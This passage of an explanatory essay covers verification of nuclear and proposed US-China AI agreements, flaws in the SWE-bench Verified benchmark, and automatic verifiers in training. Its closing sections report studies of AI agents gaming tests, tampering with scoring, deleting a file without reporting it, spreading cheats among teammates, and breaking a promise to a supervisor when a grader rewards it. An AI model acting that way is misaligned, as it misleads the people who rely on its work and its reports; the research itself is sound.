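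The proposed answer is an "information barrier", a device that takes the measurements, shows a green or red light, and stores nothing. The inspectors need to know that the device is not rigged to show green, and the hosts that it is not secretly recording. Mayhew and colleagues describe some of these systems as fairly mature, but no treaty has yet used one.

### How much verification is enough

Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known standard for verification when the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988. He told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. Inspectors could miss some hidden missiles and still meet this standard, as long as they found any dangerous number soon enough. Safeguards similarly aim to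 detect a missing significant quantity of nuclear material before it is made into a bomb.

Nitze's definition was part of a longer argument over whether verification should be "adequate" or "effective". In the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Reagan's officials considered this too weak because they thought the Soviet Union sometimes broke rules without gaining any military advantage, and that letting it do so would hurt the United States politically. They wanted "effective" verification, which would catch lesser violations as well.

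Yet Nitze's definition of "effective" covers only militarily significant violations, so it is hard to distinguish from the older meaning of "adequate". Woolf also finds that the two standards looked much alike when officials were defending a treaty. The difference reappeared in 1992, when the Secretary of State repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate but added that verification should detect "patterns of marginal violations".

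How many hidden warheads count as significant depends on the size of the arsenals. In an example from Mayhew and colleagues, a state that hides 10% of its warheads has 400 extra if the limit is 4,000, but only 10 if the limit is 100. The 10 may matter more because the other side has so few of its own. If every country had given up nuclear weapons, one or two hidden warheads could be decisive. Inspections that are good enough today may therefore be too weak for a treaty with lower limits.

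The verification a treaty needs also depends on how much the parties distrust each other. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it. American officials would not have accepted that argument about the Soviet Union in 1982.

The test-ban negotiations of 1963 show how politics can set such a threshold. American and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons for AI agreements, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty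 a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they could not use seismology to decide that 14% is acceptable and 6% is not. Each extra visit also gave the other side another opportunity to spy.

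Some arguments about inspections were really about whether to have an agreement at all. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* recounts that during the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, a Soviet ambassador compared the Americans to people arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The Soviets wanted to agree on the ban first and settle inspections later. American demands for inspections were not always sincere. In later talks on long-range missiles, President Nixon told the chief US negotiator to insist on inspections if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads. The negotiator thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept.

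In 1963 the two sides gave up on banning underground tests and signed a treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's explosions without sending inspectors.

### Enforcement and the treaties today

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds. Ifft considers responses probably the weakest part of the system, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. A government that finds a violation can complain in private, build up its own forces or leave the treaty. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. During the Cold War, some American critics opposed treaties, arguing that the United States would not respond even to violations it detected.

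The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States and Russia accused each other of violations and their joint commission could not settle the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise such concerns early and privately, because they tend to stick to accusations they have made in public. That seems sensible, though it is hard to know whether it would have saved this treaty.

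The main agreements stood as follows in April 2026:

| Agreement | What it covers | Main checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each country's own sensors and satellites | In force |
| NPT (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards | In force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Resident inspectors, short-notice visits and satellites | Collapsed in 2019 |
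| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear tests | A worldwide network of sensors, with on-site inspections after entry into force | Not in force, though most of the network operates |
| New START (2010) | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | Data exchanges, inspections and satellites | Expired in February 2026 without a replacement |

New START's inspections ended well before the treaty did. The United States and Russia paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Each country can still use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but satellites cannot show how many warheads are on a missile. Inspectors used to check that in person.

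## Checking compliance with an agreement on AI training

Satellites can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile silo, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. This makes an agreement on AI training hard to verify. The United States and China do not yet have such an agreement. Lim and Kok (September 2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Each government would presumably have to rely on the other to report honestly.

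On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research through international coordination. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

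Suppose the two countries agreed to declare every training run that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and to let inspectors monitor it. Other thresholds are possible. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the usual type of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which give figures. These four would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and three of them would also require monitoring or a licence above lower thresholds, from 10^22 to 10^25. The lowest figures come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), whose draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the premature development of superintelligence.

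Inspectors need to convert operations into a number of chips and a running time. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible average for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. This would take 10,000 chips about 29 days, or 1,000 chips about 289 days.

### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem down into separate claims. A country first declares its large clusters of chips and what it used them for, including the data, the code and the finished models. It has kept the agreement if all of these are true:

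- The declared work happened as the country described it.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The country's known clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no hidden clusters large enough to break the rules.

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework used by the IAEA. Their list has the same structure as nuclear safeguards, which require declarations to be both correct and complete.

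A country that wants to cheat will do so in whichever way inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, their chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 30%, and improving the 95% would barely change that. Small violations of different kinds can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the agreement's limit.

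### Counting chips and confirming their location

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it until it is installed in a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, since in the worst case governments could halt production.

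Chips already sold are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s working together could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about seven hours, although it seems unlikely that one owner has them all.

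Inspectors could confirm the locations of registered chips by visiting a random sample, as with containers of plutonium. If a country registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who checked on a random 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Governments may build some of this system for other reasons. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls, and suggest that these could also help monitor international agreements. They distinguish checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Checking location alone is not enough, because a chip can be where its owner says it is and still be used for prohibited work.

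Unregistered chips are the most serious difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size need large, distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in the sample. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings and use similar amounts of electricity. If a country actively hides its data centres, inspectors cannot rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

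Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other checks do. A hidden site would need 10,000 chips to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations in a month. At 10^24, it would need only 1,000, and satellites would probably miss the site. The eight proposals nevertheless focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the detection limit of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

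### Accounting for chip time

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the computing time available with the time used by declared work. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the declared work accounts for 7 million of them, the other 200,000 are far too few for a training run above the threshold.

Inspectors could estimate a cluster's total use from outside the chips, with power meters and similar sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that took longer than necessary, or for chips that used more power than the declared jobs require. The main weakness is measurement error, as it was for the plutonium plant. A cluster of 200,000 chips provides 144 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can estimate its use only to within 5%, the error could be up to 7.2 million chip-hours, slightly more than a training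 run of 10^25 operations needs. Baker and colleagues accept that these methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared use. As clusters grow, the same share is enough for a larger training run.

The chips themselves could provide more precise evidence. Secure boot aims to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could then sign a certificate of the code and data that produced a model. Such a certificate is an attestation, a signed or cryptographically protected statement that particular hardware, code or data was used. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own technologies of this kind and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s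 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not depend on the AI chips. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of each message. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message, and it is impractical to work out the message from its hash. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they would choose some at random, and the data centre's owner would have to send the original messages to a secure facility, which would check that the messages match the hashes and are consistent with the declared work.

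Each side might suspect the other of tampering with the device. Cankaya and colleagues address this with optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a cable, so that the owner can see everything the inspectors receive. Neither side then has to trust a processor that the other controls.

If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

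1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, which helps when a data centre sends millions of messages a second. But 0.1% of a billion records is a million false ones. If only one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding any.

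The device is also meant only to stop anyone from sending the results of secret work out of the data centre through the cables. It does not directly prevent the work itself. Someone must still guard the building, and the method does nothing about hidden data centres. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

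### Re-running samples of declared work

A country might also lie about what a declared job was. To check this, inspectors can repeat part of the job on computers they trust. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals during training. Inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the saved parameters, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next set of saved parameters.

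Suppose a developer divides a run into 100 intervals and falsifies five of them. Re-running 20 at random has a 68% chance of including at least one false interval, as with the plutonium containers, and takes a fifth as much computation as the original run. If the developer has to save the parameters ten times as often, the run has 1,000 shorter intervals, 50 of them false. Re-running 20 of these has about a 65% chance of including a false one and takes a tenth as much computation as re-running 20 of the longer intervals.

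Repeating the work may not give exactly the same numbers, because of rounding and differences in the order in which computers do calculations. Inspectors therefore have to allow for small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer may be able to fake records that stay within the allowed range. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such records among the open research problems. Even a perfect match confirms only the work that the country declared, so inspectors still need the bookkeeping to find undeclared work.

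### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own. Three are security features in the chips, network taps and physical sensors. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. If three layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, together they would have an 87.5% chance of detecting it. The 50% figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities and engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

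The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest, because governments already know how to run them. Large AI projects also involve many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. But a government could limit a secret project to a small group that it vets and watches closely. Baker and colleagues also warn that as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

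### What states could verify now and in five years

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers a wider range of agreements. It defines verification as "any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance". This definition includes both monitoring and judging compliance. It includes checking whether an AI system is safe only if the agreement has a rule about that.

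Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions will hold even if circumstances are unfavourable. Developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and future treaties might have to regulate even that work in detail. On these assumptions, they reach the following conclusions:

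| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Working towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
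| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Politically, the country sending knowledge or chips must accept some risk of misuse. Compliance is hard to verify for weapons because they are mobile and governments are especially secretive about them.

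An agreement on training runs would fall under the rules on computation in data centres, for which Harack and colleagues' answer changes from "no" to "yes". One scheme they describe would require special monitoring hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run tests without revealing secrets. Their "yes" is fairly convincing for data centres that inspectors know about, but less so for hidden ones. If developers can spread training over many small sites, inspectors may have to find sites of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to miss.

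### Research and the shrinking response time

Better algorithms would undermine any fixed threshold. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years. A developer could then train it without declaring anything. Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, which would make hidden sites harder to find, or by restricting the research that produces better algorithms.

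*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Such small experiments are a serious problem because clusters of that size are effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips. A government could also watch the most important researchers, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

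Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants, resident auditors, and AI systems that read a company's code and report only violations. Scher uses "verification" for anything that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping the rules, and notes that this is broader than usual. Scher says five of the 28 are not verification in the traditional sense. In one of these, world leaders publicly declare that secret AI projects are a serious offence. This might well discourage violations, but it would not help inspectors find them.

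Even if inspectors find a violation, the other country needs time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause during which two countries stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7, because it has more chips by then. Inspectors who take ten months to notice a violation would therefore be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later. Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty, detection in time to respond effectively, gets harder to meet as the pause goes on, even while both sides comply.

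Gan also calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If the other side catches it in time and resumes the race, it gets 1.0. When the chance of detection is q, the expected payoff from cheating is

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q),

which falls to 2.5 when q is about 0.32. A 32% chance of detection is therefore just enough to deter a country with these payoffs, although one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

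As the response time shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep the same chance of detecting a violation in time, so monitoring becomes more expensive. In the example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

The evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 18.9 months. Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are illustrative. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself, although in the same example the leader would still be the first to reach the most advanced level of AI after the pause. The mechanism is more credible than the figure, since a country with more chips can generally catch up faster. Governments could slow that process by limiting chip production, as two of the eight proposals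 in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would do.

### Assurance and secrecy

Inspections reveal secrets, which Gan's model does not account for. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* that the more assurance inspectors get, the more secrets they are likely to expose. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, and consider it the central political problem for some agreements. The problem may be worse for AI than it was for missiles, because someone can take an AI model by copying its parameters, whereas an American inspector who saw a Soviet missile could not take it home.

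Supporters of AI verification reply that inspectors can check a narrow claim without seeing the model or its data. Amodo, a group that builds tools for this purpose, makes this argument in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Baker and colleagues describe one method, in which the inspectors supply and operate a small cluster of computers and the inspected country controls everything that leaves the room. The country puts its model in, the inspectors run an agreed test, and only "pass" or "fail" comes out. One answer a day would reveal at most 365 bits in a year, about as much as 46 typed characters, whereas the parameters of a large model take up trillions of bits. The proposed information barriers for nuclear warheads rely on the same idea. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic, using security features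 in existing chips.

This is a good reply when inspectors know the model exists and both sides can trust the equipment. It helps much less with the search for hidden data centres, which may require visits to suspicious buildings, interviews with officials and spying. These methods can expose military secrets unrelated to AI, and there is no obvious way to reduce their results to a "pass" or "fail". Daley's argument therefore applies most strongly to hidden chips, which are probably the system's weakest point and the area where inspectors most need extra assurance.

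### What "proof" means in the US-China paper

The most recent overview of these methods is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Oversight presumably depends on people such as inspectors and auditors, and infrastructure on equipment in chips and data centres. The term "proof-based" is easier to misunderstand because it sounds like formal verification.

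In work on AI agreements, "proof" usually means evidence that a computation took place as its owner claims, and it probably means that here too. "Proof of training", for example, is a record that lets an inspector confirm that particular code and data produced a particular model, often by re-running samples of the training. Cryptographers can also prove that a program gave a certain output without revealing the data it used. Such a proof can be mathematically rigorous, and under standard assumptions a false claim would almost never pass. But it shows only that the program ran and gave that output, which can be shown just as well for a program that trains a dangerous model.

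Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, uses the word in both senses in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong writes that mathematical proof can sometimes show whether code written by a model behaves as claimed, and that cryptography can "prove to an outside party that something happened" without revealing the model's parameters or data. Both statements are correct, but neither kind of proof shows that the model itself is safe.

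### A compliant run can produce a dangerous model

A company can comply with the agreement and still train a dangerous model. Suppose it declares a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, and inspectors confirm the run's size, data and code and establish that the country had no other large runs. The model might still help someone build a biological weapon, because the agreement required only that the company declare the run and accept monitoring. Another company might use better algorithms or different data to train a more dangerous model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and it would not have to declare anything.

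Baker and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this gap. Even if inspectors can show that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain level on a risk test, someone still has to validate the rule, which means establishing that it addresses the danger. The number of operations is a convenient proxy because inspectors can measure it without understanding the model, but for the same reason it indicates little about what the model can do.

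Governments could also require every large model to pass a test for biological risk before its release. The monitoring equipment could then also confirm that the company had tested the model it actually trained and not a safer substitute. The result would still be only as informative as the test. Baker and colleagues regard designing good tests as an unsolved problem, separate from designing inspections. They point out that inspectors with a perfect set of tests could still not know about a hidden model that they ought to be testing.

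## SWE-bench Verified and automatic answer checkers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, and it soon became a standard measure of how well AI models write software. "Verified" refers to the tasks, though someone who reads that a model scored 80% might think it refers to the model or its code. According to the SWE-bench website, human reviewers checked that the task descriptions were clear, the tests were correct and the tasks were solvable.

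The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that the projects' developers had since fixed. An AI model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs tests that failed on the old code and tests that passed on it. All of them should now pass, which suggests that the edit solved the problem and broke nothing else.

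Many of the tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which a user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required the program to show a warning in the exact words the project's developers later agreed on, in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately graded each task's description and tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe), and OpenAI rejected a task if any of them gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another major fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI took the final 500 from the remaining 540 or so. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

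In Boehm's terms, the screening was closer to validation than to verification, because the reviewers were judging whether each test captured what the report called for. They mainly looked for tests that would reject a correct program, and had only a box for general comments to note tests that would accept a wrong one. In one task that OpenAI presents as a good example, a function crashed on a particular algebraic expression, and the new test checks only that expression. A reviewer wrote that the test would cover "all possible solutions", which is true in the sense that every correct program passes, but a program that fixed the crash only for that expression would pass too.

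### OpenAI's audit

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

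In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct program that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other faults. A further 5.1% had other problems.

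The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set, because the engineers examined only tasks that were difficult for o3. But 82 tasks are already 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The true share may be higher, because overly lenient tests are most likely to turn up among the tasks that a model solves every time, and the audit left those out.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in models' training data. The tasks and their fixes are public, and AI developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the task did not state, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment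 word for word. Gemini produced the exact fix and its line numbers from only a task's identification number. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the answers during training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that nobody should publish a ranking without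 audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. That seems reasonable, given that three reviewers per task had missed so many faults.

### A program that passes every test and is still wrong

One of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Django lets usernames contain letters, digits and the symbols `_ . @ + -`. It enforced this with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which the brackets list the permitted characters and the dollar sign marks the end of the text. Suppose a tester tries four names:

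| Username | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| `anna` | Accept | Accept |
| `anna.b+1` | Accept | Accept |
| `anna smith` | Reject | Reject |
| (empty) | Reject | Reject |

The program passes every test, but in Python the dollar sign also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. The program therefore accepts "anna" followed by a line break, even though line breaks aren't permitted, and someone could register a second account whose name looks the same as Anna's. Replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text, fixes this.

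Another hundred ordinary names would not have exposed the bug, and nobody can try every possible name. A proof checker is also automatic and gives a yes or a no, but it would check a claim about all texts, such as "for every text s, if the program accepts s, then s is not empty and contains only permitted characters." Nobody could prove this about the faulty program, because it is false, and an attempt would get stuck on the final line break. Once the programmer fixes the bug, the claim can be proved, and it covers names of any length.

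However, Django allows letters from any alphabet by default, so an impostor could still register "anna" with a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one. Preventing this requires a better specification.

### Verifiers in training

Developers use automatic checkers to train models as well as to test them, and often call the checker a "verifier". In an influential early version, the verifier was a language model. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, worked with 8,500 school arithmetic problems. They had one model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. This improved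 results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

The labels did not reflect the reasoning, so a solution that added 2 and 2 where it should have multiplied them would still count as correct. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged this. They also noticed that a small verifier worked surprisingly well with a large solver, which suggested that the verifier relied on fairly crude clues.

Results improved as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. For instance, if one solution in 1,000 were wrong but got a very high score, a set of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a set of 1,000 about a 63% chance.

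More recent training often uses a fixed program as the checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training openly available language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that answers which earn a reward become more likely. Here the reward is a fixed amount α if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. In a common version of the method, training tries to maximise

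average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

where the second term discourages the model from changing too much and β sets how strongly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several checks for this purpose under "ground-truth verification", including proof checkers, unit tests (small tests of a program's parts) and database lookups. These checks differ greatly in what they establish. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that they effectively eliminate the risk of "reward hacking", since a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That is fair for proof checkers, apart from the occasional soundness bug. But a compiler will accept many programs that do the wrong thing, and the survey itself concedes that models will learn to pass a check without doing what it was meant to test.

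Suppose a model properly solves 60 of 100 programming tasks and, in another 10, finds an edit that passes the tests without solving the problem. Under the formula, it earns 70α, and training will reinforce all 70 answers equally unless the check improves.

### How often agents cheat

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted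 a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table gives some of the results. Those for the two Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
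| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom scores is too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios, but the small differences near the top may not mean much. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data. This avoids the contamination that ruined SWE-bench Verified, but outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's choice of scenarios and its judgment of what counts as cheating.

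Cheating rates also vary widely with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. That instruction comes close to presenting the tests as the goal, which may explain part of the result. But 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

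Investigators can also miss cheating. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the resulting figures as lower bounds. Efroni addresses this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one, but this method counts only uses of the planted loopholes.

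### Learning to please the grader

A model that tries to do what its user wants will behave the same as one that tries to get high marks, as long as the marks reward what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards programs that put text in single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Python treats both styles the same, so neither is better.

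Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure is

(share of programs with single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share when the leadership prefers them).

If the shares were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that habitually used single quotes would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

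They applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that included reinforcement learning but no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between the users, the leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

A second experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to complete its task. After exposure to documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. After documents with the roles reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

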